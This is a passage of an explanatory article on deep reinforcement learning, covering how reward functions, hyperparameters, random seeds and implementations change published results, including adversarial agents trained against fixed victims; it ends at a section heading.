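# How reward design and hyperparameters change deep reinforcement-learning results and the attacks that agents learn

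## What does the result of a deep reinforcement-learning experiment depend on?

Deep reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error, without being shown the right ones. A programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make the total as large as possible. Researchers have used the method to play Go and video games, control simulated robots and defend simulated computer networks. They have also used it to test other systems, by rewarding the network when the other system fails.

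Two teams can run an algorithm of the same name on the same problem and get very different results. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out that popular algorithms are sensitive to details of the code and to hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training. They add that the usual ways of running experiments produce weak statistical evidence.

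### States, actions, rewards and returns

Booth, Knox and colleagues use a toy problem called Hungry Thirsty in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. An agent, the program that acts and learns, moves on a four-by-four grid. Food is in one corner and water in another, and walls block some moves. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move in one of four directions, eat or drink. Eating works only at the food and only when the agent is not thirsty. The agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step, and it counts as hungry unless it ate on the previous step. The aim is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

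The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. In this example, it consists of the agent's square, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty, which makes 64 possible states for any one placement of the food and water. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. A lookup table could hold the whole policy for 64 states, but it would be too large if the state were a camera image or the condition of a computer network. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead, which is what "deep" refers to. An episode is one pass through the 200 steps. This setup is a Markov decision process, which means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

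The simplest reward function for this problem gives 1 at each step on which the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise. Training does not maximise the next reward but the return, the sum of rewards from now to the end of the episode, in which later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent is hungry for five steps and then fed for three. The plain sum of rewards is 3. The return at the start is 1.60 with γ = 0.9 and about 0.05 with γ = 0.5. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 1 − 1/T looks ahead on the order of T steps, which means 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and two for γ = 0.5. Opposite corners of the grid are at least six moves apart, and at γ = 0.5 a reward six steps away has a weight of 1/64. The discount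 factor is formally part of the problem, but researchers mostly pick it for convenience, and Booth and colleagues note that one can equally well treat it as a hyperparameter.

### The training loop

Training starts from a network with random weights, so the network's first choices are more or less arbitrary. Training then repeats the same few operations, often millions of times.

1. The agent acts in the environment with its current policy, with some randomness so that it also tries actions that do not look best at the moment.
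2. The program records what happened at each step: the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
3. From these records it estimates values, that is, how much return the agent can expect from a given state or from a given action in that state.
4. It changes the network's weights slightly, so that actions with higher estimated value become more likely.
5. The agent acts again with the changed policy, and the new records differ from the old ones because the policy does.

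The fifth step distinguishes reinforcement learning from training an image classifier on a fixed set of labelled pictures, because the learner produces its own data. If an agent in the grid never happens to drink and then eat during its early episodes, every reward in its records is 0 and it has nothing to learn from. Another agent, with the same code but different random numbers, may happen to do both in its first episode and build on that. Small early differences between agents can therefore grow during training.

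Algorithms differ mainly in the third and fourth steps. Value-based methods such as DQN (deep Q-network) train a network to predict the return from each action, and the policy is to take the action with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) train the network to output action probabilities directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy.

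Theory gives no general reason to expect two runs of the same deep reinforcement-learning experiment to end with the same policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) gives the classical result that Q-learning, the ancestor of DQN, converges to the correct values if the table of values is finite, rewards are bounded, the learning rate shrinks in the right way, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. Once a neural network replaces the table, Q-learning may diverge (Ding, 2026). Policy-gradient methods provably converge for many common kinds of policy, but only to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, and their estimates of how to change the policy can be very noisy.

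### The choices behind a reported number

A published score therefore depends on a series of decisions, some of which are rarely mentioned in the abstract. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained agents to protect simulated computer networks from an intruder, and *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* describes their set-up fully enough to serve as an example.

| Choice | What it settles | In the experiments of Bates and colleagues |
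|---|---|---|
| Environment | The states, the actions and their effects | Two simulators: Yawning Titan with 2 to 50 computers, MiniCAGE with 13; episodes of 100 steps |
| Reward function | What training maximises | Five versions in Yawning Titan, four in MiniCAGE |
| Algorithm | How data change the policy | PPO, with further runs using DQN |
| Code | The details that the algorithm's name leaves open | The Stable-Baselines3 library |
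| Hyperparameters | Learning rate, network size and similar settings | The library's defaults, with no search for better ones |
| Random seeds | Initial weights and all later chance events | 25 independent runs per setting |
| Training length | When learning stops | 0.5 million steps for 2 computers, rising to 2.5 million for 50; 2.5 million in MiniCAGE |
| Evaluation rule | Which policies count, and by what measure | 1,000 episodes with each final policy, scored by the number of compromised computers |

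A run is one complete training of an agent, and its random seed is the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Tuning means trying several hyperparameter settings and keeping the best. Bates and colleagues did no tuning and say that it might have improved any of their results. Skipping tuning is reasonable as long as it is skipped for every agent in the comparison. If a team tunes its own method but runs the rival method with default settings, the difference in scores reflects the tuning as well as the methods.

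The evaluation rule can matter just as much. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained agents to defeat simulated robots. They tuned hyperparameters by hand and by searching 100 random settings, then reported the win rate of the best of five runs against each opponent. This is fair for their purpose, because one winning attacker is enough to prove that a weakness exists. But the best run would be a poor guide to how often a new run would find the weakness, and an average over all five would be better.

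### Training reward and task score

The reward differs from the other entries in the table because it can affect the result in two separate ways. It shapes the policy during training, and researchers often use it again afterwards to measure how good the policy is. The task score measures how well the agent did the task and does not depend on the reward used in training.

Booth and colleagues keep the two apart in their notation. Let r be the reward function, D the algorithm together with its hyperparameters, and π(r, D) the policy that comes out of training with them. Let M(τ) be the task score of an episode τ. The result of the experiment is then

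E[M(τ)], where π(r, D) produces the episodes τ,

and E stands for the average. The reward affects this number only through the policy, while M stays the same whatever the reward was. In Hungry Thirsty, M is the number of steps out of 200 on which the agent is not hungry.

Some arithmetic shows why the separation is necessary. The reward described earlier, 1 for each step without hunger, is called a sparse reward because the agent gets it only when it achieves the goal itself. Singh, Lewis and Barto, who devised an earlier form of the problem, found that another reward worked best in their version. It gives −0.05 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it is only hungry, 1.0 when it is fed but thirsty and 0.5 when it is neither. This is a dense reward, which gives a signal at every step. Its small gain for drinking while hungry is an example of reward shaping, the addition of rewards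 for intermediate progress. If an agent spends 40 steps of an episode hungry and thirsty, 100 only hungry, 6 fed but thirsty and 54 neither, the sparse reward adds up to 60 without discounting and the dense one to 30. Two agents that behaved this way, one trained on each reward, would have the same task score of 60, but comparing their reward totals would suggest that one was twice as good as the other.

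Bates and colleagues report that earlier work in network defence had judged agents only by the average reward per episode and its variance. One of Bates and colleagues' own reward functions gives +1 at each step on which no computer is compromised, so a 100-step episode can total between 0 and 100. Another gives −1 at each step for each compromised computer, so the total for the same number of steps can fall to −5,000 in a network of 50 computers. Totals on such different scales cannot be meaningfully compared.

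They also found that the reward can miss events altogether. In these simulators, the intruder and the defender act one after the other within each step, and the program computes the reward at the end of the step. If the intruder takes over a computer and the defender restores it straight away, the break-in doesn't affect the reward. Their "ground truth" score therefore counts the compromised computers both during each step and at its end, and uses the larger number.

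Someone still has to decide how to calculate a task score of this kind. This one counts all computers equally, though an operator would presumably mind losing a central server more than losing a single desktop machine. Its advantage is that it applies the same choice to every agent in the comparison. Even when everyone uses the same reward, a respectable return may hide a failure at the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated swimmer that reaches a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing.

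### How an attacker fits the same scheme

So far the environment has been a grid or a network with fixed rules. Suppose it contains a second agent, the victim, and the learner is an attacker trying to make the victim fail. What happens next depends on both agents' actions, so this is a game rather than an ordinary decision problem.

It turns back into one as soon as the victim stops learning. Gleave and colleagues assume a victim with a fixed policy, and from the attacker's side such a victim is one more part of the world that responds to actions in a regular, partly random way. If a is the attacker's action and b the victim's, the attacker faces

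P(next state | state, a) = Σ_b π_victim(b | state) · P(next state | state, a, b),

that is, the rules of the game averaged over what the victim might do. Say that in a certain state the victim turns left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and that a given action of the attacker makes it fall half the time if it turns left and never if it turns right. For the attacker, this action simply has a 40% chance of success. It need not know why. In the set-up of Gleave and colleagues the attacker has no access to the victim's weights and must learn these chances by playing, with the same training loop as any other agent.

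*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states the conditions under which the reduction is exact. If the victim's policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, the attacker's problem is a Markov decision process, and its optimal policy is a best response, meaning the best play against that victim. If the victim also has a memory that the attacker cannot see, the attacker has only partial information, and the same visible state can call for different actions. This matters in practice because many of the robot victims in *Adversarial Policies* had recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step. If the victim keeps learning, the probabilities in the formula shift during training, and Q-learning's convergence guarantee no longer applies.

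Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is realistic because standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining does not introduce new faults. The attacker can also be the fixed side. Bates and colleagues trained defenders against an intruder with a fixed strategy, which in Yawning Titan attacked on 90% of its turns and did nothing on the rest. When both sides have to learn, they can take turns being frozen. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes a family of methods that fix the opponents, treat their behaviour as part of the environment and solve the resulting single-agent problem.

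A result obtained against a fixed opponent is specific to that pair of agents. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state game in which one player earns a return of 6.71 against a certain fixed opponent, but can guarantee at most 4.74 against an opponent who plays as well as possible. The extra 1.97 comes from the fixed opponent's mistakes. Someone testing a system wants to find those mistakes, but an attacker's success rate against one victim does not measure its strength against others.

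What counts as a mistake depends on the attacker's reward. Gleave and colleagues gave their attacker a positive reward at the end of an episode for a win and a negative one for a loss or a tie, so forcing a draw did not count as a success. If it had, training would have favoured different behaviour. The reward also affects attack diversity, which is how much one attacker's attacks differ from one another. As Ding notes, every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state. An attacker facing a fixed victim without hidden memory can therefore reach the highest possible return with a single way of winning from each position, and its attacks may vary only because of chance and different starting positions. A tester who wants several different attacks has to build that aim into the reward or the training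 procedure.

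## How much do hyperparameters and random seeds change the result?

In 2017, Henderson and colleagues trained the same agent ten times, changing only the random seed. They used TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a forerunner of PPO that also limits how far one update can move the policy. They trained the agent on HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. When they split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the difference between two averages with the scatter inside each group, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016, below the usual significance threshold of p = 0.05.

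Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2017), in *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control*, had already reported the same split, and the two teams overlapped. They also ran the test on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the two halves did not differ significantly (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). The famous number is the more striking of these two results, and it comes from just one of the 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five. All ten runs had the same settings, so there was no real difference to find, and even a valid test would give a significant result for about one random split in twenty. The experiment shows that an average of five runs can mislead badly, but it does not measure how often that happens. This was a practical concern at the time, as Henderson and colleagues found papers that averaged fewer than five runs or reported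 only the best few, and Islam and colleagues noted that some public code included a routine for finding the best seed.

### Network size and code

Hyperparameters such as network size can greatly change an agent's return. In experiments by Henderson and colleagues, PPO with a policy network of two layers of 64 units reached a return of 2790 on Hopper after two million steps. With layers of 400 and 300 units, a size that other papers also used, it reached 61. Both figures are averages of five runs, with standard errors of 62 and 33, so the choice of seeds cannot plausibly explain the gap. On HalfCheetah, the same change lowered PPO's return from 2201 to −1180.

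On Hopper, the large policy network hurt PPO but not TRPO, which scored 2980 with the large network and 2674 with the small one. PPO still scored 2704 when only its value network, which estimates returns, was large. Henderson and colleagues measured how much each PPO update changed the action probabilities, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The average change was 33.5 times higher with the large policy network. PPO is supposed to keep its updates small, so they suggest that a larger network may need a different learning rate or clip range, the setting that limits PPO's updates.

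They also ran several public implementations of the same algorithm with the same hyperparameters. The table gives the average return and its standard error over five runs. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is another algorithm for tasks with continuous actions.

| Algorithm and code | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO, original code | 2674 ± 227 | 1939 ± 140 |
| TRPO, rllab | 1303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
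| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 1632 ± 459 | 4198 ± 606 |
| DDPG, rllab++ | 593 ± 155 | 2771 ± 535 |
| DDPG, rllab | 749 ± 271 | 1573 ± 385 |

Of the three TRPO implementations, OpenAI Baselines performed best on Hopper and by far the worst on HalfCheetah. Whether a new method beat TRPO on HalfCheetah could therefore depend on which implementation it was compared with. The differences come from details that papers often leave out, such as the optimiser used to fit the value function.

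Even which network is better varies between studies. Islam and colleagues found the 400-and-300 network clearly best for TRPO on HalfCheetah (t = −13.4 against the small network). In Henderson and colleagues' later results, it has no advantage over the small one in any of the three TRPO codebases. The earlier experiments used a different activation function (the non-linear step between layers) and trained for much longer. Either difference could be responsible, but the two papers' figures don't separate their effects.

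### Why small differences grow

Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, point to two features of reinforcement learning that ordinary supervised learning lacks. One is the feedback described earlier, in which the policy produces the data that train the next policy. The other concerns what the value network learns to predict. In supervised learning the correct label for a picture stays the same throughout training. In Q-learning, the target for an action's value is

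r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The second part is the network's own current estimate, a practice called bootstrapping. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99 and the network puts the value of the next state at 10. The target is 9.9. If updates made for quite different states then happen to push that estimate down to 4, the target becomes 3.96, although nothing in the environment has changed. DQN reduces the problem by computing targets from an older copy of the network, but how often to refresh the copy is then another hyperparameter.

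The two effects reinforce each other. A learning rate that is slightly too high makes the value estimates worse, the policy acts on them and visits different states, and the next estimates are learned from those states. Chance differences between seeds grow in the same way. The best value for one setting can also depend on the others. The best learning rate, for example, depends on the size of the network, the number of steps used in each update and how much the agent explores, because all of these affect both the data and the targets.

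When the software is fully deterministic, the seed accounts for all of the difference between runs. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents a training toolkit for the robot simulator Gazebo, tested this on a hovering task with five runs per condition. Runs from the same seed produced identical evaluation curves and identical network weights at every checkpoint. Runs from different seeds had an average final return of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7% of the average.

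Obando-Ceron and colleagues write that the moving data and targets "may be largely to blame" for the inconsistencies they observed, and their caution seems right. If this explanation is correct, supervised learning should vary less from seed to seed, and reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset should fall in between. The first prediction has good support, but recent work on fixed datasets, described below, complicates the second.

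### How far apart are runs with different seeds?

Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic, an algorithm that reuses old data and rewards some randomness in the policy) 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. This let them examine the whole distribution of results, not just the average. Some distributions were roughly bell-shaped, others had a long tail on one side, and others had two peaks. A standard test gave evidence against a normal distribution in about 68% of cases.

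On a task called pendulum-swingup, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with returns near 0, while the others learned the task. The average return of such a group is not close to the return of any actual run, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the average left out the cluster of failed runs. The failure rate also helps explain the old experiment with two groups of five runs. If each run fails with probability 0.3, five runs contain no failures about 17% of the time and three or more about 16% of the time, so two careful teams could each run the same code five times and reach opposite conclusions about it.

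To compare tasks, Tanaka and Mahmood take the gap between the 5th and the 95th percentile of the runs, as a share of the possible range of scores. If the possible scores run from 0 to 1000 and the two percentiles are 200 and 900, the spread is 70%. In their supervised-learning experiments, in which they trained image classifiers 100 times, the spread never exceeded 5%. On the 21 tasks where every algorithm had at least some reasonable runs, the averages were:

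| Algorithm | Average spread between runs |
|---|---|
| PPO | 29.3% |
| SAC | 19.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 18.2% |
| TD-MPC | 12.0% |

TD-MPC learns a model of the environment and uses it to predict a few steps ahead; TD-MPC2 is its successor. Both also learned from less data than the other two algorithms and had a higher median score, so a smaller spread doesn't have to mean worse performance. But the table leaves out 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm did badly in nearly all its runs, because consistent failure also produces a small spread. TD-MPC did badly on 17 of the 48 tasks in this comparison.

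Tanaka and Mahmood also tried normalising the signals inside the networks, which keeps them on a similar scale during training. This narrowed the spread for PPO but did little or nothing for SAC. On five Atari games, the spread was 17.4% for DQN and 14.3% for its successor Rainbow. Rainbow was therefore not much more predictable, but it was clearly better, since its near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones.

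### Settings that fit the seeds used for tuning

Seeds also complicate hyperparameter tuning, because the best of many settings may owe part of its score to lucky seeds. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) tested three automatic tuning methods on all the main settings of PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, and of SAC on Pendulum. Each method had a budget of ten full training runs. The study then trained agents with the chosen settings on new seeds. DEHB is an evolutionary search that drops weak settings early, and PB2 changes the settings while agents train. Lower scores are better in the results below.

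| Task and tuning method | Seeds used for tuning | Cost on those seeds | Cost on new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DEHB | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| Acrobot, DEHB | 5 | 79.3 | 465.1 |
| Acrobot, random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| Acrobot, random search | 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 1 | 77.8 | 840.7 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 3 | 133.3 | 171.0 |

On Acrobot, the settings that looked best during tuning did almost five times worse on new seeds. Tuning on three seeds helped random search and PB2 considerably, but more seeds were not always better. DEHB's settings for Acrobot did worse on new seeds after tuning on five, and random search's cost on Pendulum rose from 159 with three tuning seeds to 398 with five. Eimer and colleagues think that averaging over many seeds makes the search itself harder. Some of the standard deviations are nearly as large as the averages, so the exact order of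 the numbers means little, but the gap between the last two columns is robust. If a paper reports its own method's score on the tuning seeds and a rival's score on new ones, its method gets an advantage that may be larger than any real difference between the two.

Eimer and colleagues also varied the hyperparameters one at a time, with five seeds for each setting, and found that nearly all of them mattered. The worst value of a hyperparameter came within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of 126 comparisons. However, they estimated that one or two hyperparameters explained most of the variation in performance on each task. These differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate was most important on Acrobot and the clip range on Pendulum. Because nobody could have known which hyperparameters would matter most before running the experiments, they recommend tuning as many as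 possible rather than the usual two or three.

Two of their findings are more encouraging. Performance mostly fell gradually as a setting moved away from its best value, and Pendulum and Acrobot showed almost no complicated interactions between settings. The second finding seems to conflict with the PPO failure on Hopper, which looks like an interaction between network size and update size. But Pendulum and Acrobot are small problems, and harder ones may still have such interactions. In practice, tuning need not take many training runs. On harder robot and video-game tasks, DEHB with at most 64 runs generally matched or beat settings that other researchers had tuned by hand, in one case with 810 runs.

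The same sensitivity appears in network defence. *SoK* (2026), a review of pitfalls in applying deep reinforcement learning to cybersecurity, reports an experiment with PPO in MiniCAGE, one of the simulators that Bates and colleagues used. Its baseline was the default settings of the Stable-Baselines3 library, which Bates and colleagues also used. Changing the learning rate, discount factor or clip range alone drastically changed performance after 2.5 million steps, averaged over twenty agents per setting. With two of these changes, the agents were still improving when training stopped, so training length also affected the comparison. Bates and colleagues' comparison of rewards therefore holds for the default settings and might change after tuning.

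### Do good settings carry over?

Researchers usually take hyperparameters from an earlier paper, or tune them on a few tasks and use the result on the rest. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested this practice with 108,000 training runs on 26 Atari games. They varied 12 kinds of hyperparameter in two existing agents, DER and DrQ(ε), with five seeds each. Both agents descend from DQN and were designed to learn from only 100,000 actions per game. The team also trained them on 40 million game frames, or about 10 million actions.

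The right hyperparameters depend on how much data the agent learns from. In 2019 a team introduced SiMPLe, an algorithm for learning from 100,000 actions, and showed that it beat Rainbow, then the strongest method. But that comparison ran Rainbow with hyperparameters meant for more data. A second team kept Rainbow's algorithm, retuned its hyperparameters for the smaller amount, and beat SiMPLe. Their version, Data Efficient Rainbow (DER), updated its network after every step instead of every fourth step.

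Obando-Ceron and colleagues measure a hyperparameter's consistency by ranking its values from best to worst in each condition, treating values whose results overlap as partly tied. For each value, they take the difference between its highest and lowest rank across conditions and divide it by the largest possible difference. The score is the average over all values. Suppose three learning rates rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another. Their ranks differ by 2, 0 and 2, and the largest possible difference is 2, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67. If the order were the same in both games, the score would be 0.

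Good settings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with scores below 0.5 for every hyperparameter, but this was the easiest case because the two agents are closely related. Settings mostly did not carry over from the small amount of data to the large one. One of the least consistent was Adam's epsilon, a small constant that mainly keeps the optimiser from dividing by a number close to zero, and which hardly anyone would think to tune. Consistency was worst between games. For example, the ranking of batch sizes (the number of stored steps used in one update) was nearly reversed between Kangaroo and Gopher.

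Hyperparameters also matter outside Atari. *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) describes a simulated car that learned to park with PPO. The settings found for perpendicular parking also worked for diagonal parking, but failed for parallel parking even after the reward was adjusted. Parallel parking required different learning rates, larger buffers and batches, and longer training. However, sensitivity varies by task. *Enhancing RL Generalizability in Robotics through SHAP Analysis of Algorithms and Hyperparameters* (2026) compared four robot tasks and found HalfCheetah the most sensitive to settings, while InvertedPendulum, a simple balancing task, stayed stable across most of the range. Islam and colleagues had also found HalfCheetah more sensitive than Hopper. Since so much of the classic evidence comes from HalfCheetah, it probably overstates the problem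 for easy tasks.

### Measuring sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, define an algorithm as sensitive if it needs separate tuning for each environment to perform well. An algorithm is insensitive if a single setting does nearly as well everywhere.

Returns in different environments are on different scales, so the first step is to make them comparable. Let p(e, h) be the average return during training in environment e with setting h, averaged over many seeds. Let p₅(e) and p₉₅(e) be the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results in that environment. The normalised score is

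Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e)),

which is 0 for a result at the 5th percentile and 1 for one at the 95th. For a set E of environments, the sensitivity is then

Φ = (1/|E|) Σₑ maxₕ Γ(e, h) − maxₕ (1/|E|) Σₑ Γ(e, h).

The first term is the average, over all environments, of the score that the best setting for each environment achieves there. The second is the highest average score that any single setting achieves across all environments. Φ can never be negative, because the best setting for each environment scores at least as high there as the shared setting does.

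An invented case with three settings and two tasks shows the calculation.

| Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Best setting for each task | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

When hyperparameters are tuned separately for each task, the best settings are A for the first task and B for the second, and the algorithm's average score is 0.95. The best shared setting is C, which is not the best for either task but gives an average score of 0.75. The sensitivity is the difference between these averages, 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20.

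An algorithm can have a low Φ and still perform badly. One that fails equally with every setting has a sensitivity of 0, so Adkins and colleagues plot sensitivity against the separately tuned score. Sensitivity also depends on the choice of environments. If the example included a third task on which every setting scored 1.0, the separately tuned average would be 0.97, the shared-setting average 0.83, and the sensitivity only 0.13. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could add easy environments to lower the sensitivity, though normalising the scores partly counteracts this.

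The second measure, the effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of hyperparameters that must differ between environments to reach 95% of the separately tuned score, with the rest kept at their values in the best shared setting. In the example, the target is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Using C on one task and the specialist on the other gives only 0.85, so both tasks need their own setting. The dimensionality is 1 if A and B differ from C only in the learning rate, and 2 if B also has a different batch size. Two algorithms with the same Φ can have very different dimensionalities, and the one with the lower dimensionality is much easier to tune.

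Adkins and colleagues applied both measures to PPO and six variants in five simulated robot tasks. They tried five values for each of four hyperparameters, or 625 settings, and ran each setting 200 times per task and variant, for over 4.3 million runs. The best settings differed widely even among such similar tasks. For plain PPO, the best weight on the bonus for random exploration was 0.001 on Hopper and 0.1 on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. The best learning rate for the policy was ten times lower on Hopper than on the other four tasks.

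The six variants normalise some quantity during training, such as the observations or the advantages (estimates of how much better an action was than expected). None of them both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity, although many researchers believed that such normalisation makes PPO easier to tune, since the same learning rate would then suit tasks with large and small rewards. All three ways of normalising advantages raised both the tuned score and the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more. Normalising observations may have lowered sensitivity slightly, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. Compressing the value targets with a logarithm lowered the score, perhaps because rewards in these five tasks did not differ enough in size for it to help.

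Part of an apparent improvement can thus come from a greater reliance on tuning, so a user who reuses published settings may not get the benefit that thorough tuning for one task gives. The pattern stayed mostly the same when Adkins and colleagues left out any one of the five tasks, but it was found only for these tasks and PPO. It is compatible with the narrower spread that Tanaka and Mahmood found for PPO with normalisation, because they normalised different quantities and measured differences between seeds at one setting, whereas Φ averages over seeds and measures differences between settings.

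### Fixed datasets, shared defaults and pretrained models

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that hyperparameters matter, but the findings on seeds are more mixed. The largest study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), trained policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour. This is offline learning, so the agents never affected their own training data. Hyperparameter settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and in 83% after outliers were removed. Among the best quarter of settings, the two caused about equal variation. Extra seeds therefore cannot make up for a poor hyperparameter search, but once the search has found a good region, seeds matter about as much as the remaining choice of setting.

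Offline agents do not collect their own data, yet they are clearly sensitive to hyperparameters, so an agent's influence on its data is probably not the whole cause of sensitivity. That influence may still magnify the effect of the seed. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) reports small differences between seeds for four offline algorithms that learn to reach given goals, with average variances that correspond to a standard deviation of roughly five to seven percentage points in the success rate. However, no experiment here trained the same algorithm with and without control over its data.

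Omi and colleagues also replicate Eimer and colleagues' finding on a larger scale. One to three hyperparameters dominated for most algorithms, and in the robot and navigation tasks, which ones dominated often depended on the dataset. In Atari, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. Tuning could also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. Across 49 datasets, IQL ranked below BCQ with published settings but above it after tuning.

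They then tried to find better defaults. For each hyperparameter, they took the median value among the best 10% of runs on other tasks, then used these medians on new tasks without further tuning. On a scale where 1 is the performance of the policy that produced the data, the library's existing defaults scored 0.47, the new defaults 0.70 and full tuning 0.93. The new defaults, shared across tasks, therefore gave half the improvement that full tuning did. The remaining gap of 0.23 is still large, and is close to a measure of what Adkins and colleagues call sensitivity.

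Another approach is to design the algorithm so that one setting works widely. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) tested their algorithm, MR.Q, with a single set of hyperparameters on 118 environments from four benchmarks. Its average performance was competitive with both general methods and methods specialised for one benchmark, so users without the means to tune need not accept poor performance. Obando-Ceron and colleagues had written that a single set of hyperparameters "will never suffice" for strong performance across all environments. The MR.Q results make this claim seem too pessimistic but do not refute it, because a good average can include weak results in some environments. MR.Q's sensitivity to hyperparameters would depend on how much separate tuning could improve its performance.

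The seed changed results least in studies that used reinforcement learning to further train language models. *MLToolBench* (2026) describes agents that do machine-learning work and use a model with 35 billion parameters. Three runs that rewarded only the final outcome had success rates of 48.0%, 46.8% and 48.8% with different seeds. *DAGent* (2026) reports standard deviations below 1.6 percentage points over three seeds for web-research agents, and no seed reversed the ranking of the two training algorithms it compared.

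A likely reason is that all the runs in *MLToolBench* began from the same trained model, which could already do part of the job, so no run depended on chance for its first success as an agent with random weights does. But there were only three runs. Even if 30% of runs failed, as they did for PPO on pendulum-swingup, all three would succeed about a third of the time. These experiments also changed only the seed, so they do not show how the same models would have fared with another learning rate.

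## Why does rescaling or shaping a reward matter if the best policy stays the same?

Researchers often multiply a reward by a constant to keep it in a convenient range, or add bonuses to speed up learning. Some of these changes provably preserve the optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return. They can still determine whether a neural network learns anything, so reward scale is effectively another hyperparameter. Other changes seem equally harmless but make a different policy optimal.

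### Scaling, shifting and step penalties

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes the optimal policy. If all rewards become ten times larger, so do all returns, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

Adding a constant c to every reward is also neutral if the task goes on for ever. It raises the return of every policy by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c / (1 − γ),

which is 100 for c = 1 and γ = 0.99. The same goes for episodes of fixed length. In Hungry Thirsty, with its 200 steps, adding 1 to each reward adds 200 to every undiscounted return.

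Adding a constant to every reward can change which policies are best when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a grid in which the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. The best policy takes the shortest path. Adding 1 to every reward makes them all 0, so wandering forever is as good as reaching the goal. A positive reward per step can encourage an agent just to survive. Hopper gives a bonus for each step the robot stays up, and Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG learned merely to survive until the 1,000-step limit.

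A penalty per step can reverse a choice in the same way. Suppose an attacker has two ways to make a victim fail, and there is no discounting. One takes two steps and gives a reward of 10, and the other takes six steps and gives 12. Without a penalty, the longer route is better. With a penalty of 1 per step, the returns are 10 − 2 = 8 and 12 − 6 = 6, so the shorter route is better. The switch happens at a penalty of 0.5, where both returns are 9. If the episode always lasted ten steps, a penalty of 1 per step would subtract 10 from both returns, and the longer route would still be better.

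Discounting also favours shorter routes. If the reward comes on the last step, the shorter route is worth 9.9 and the longer one 11.4 at γ = 0.99, but at γ = 0.9 they are worth 9.0 and 7.1. Adding a step penalty or lowering γ only to speed up training may therefore change which attack the agent learns.

Penalties also do not reliably save time. In *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions*, Nakanishi and Akiyama (2025) penalised useless actions in an automated search for hardware weaknesses. The effect on training time ranged from a 28% cut to a 57% increase, with an average saving of about 5%.

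### Potential-based shaping

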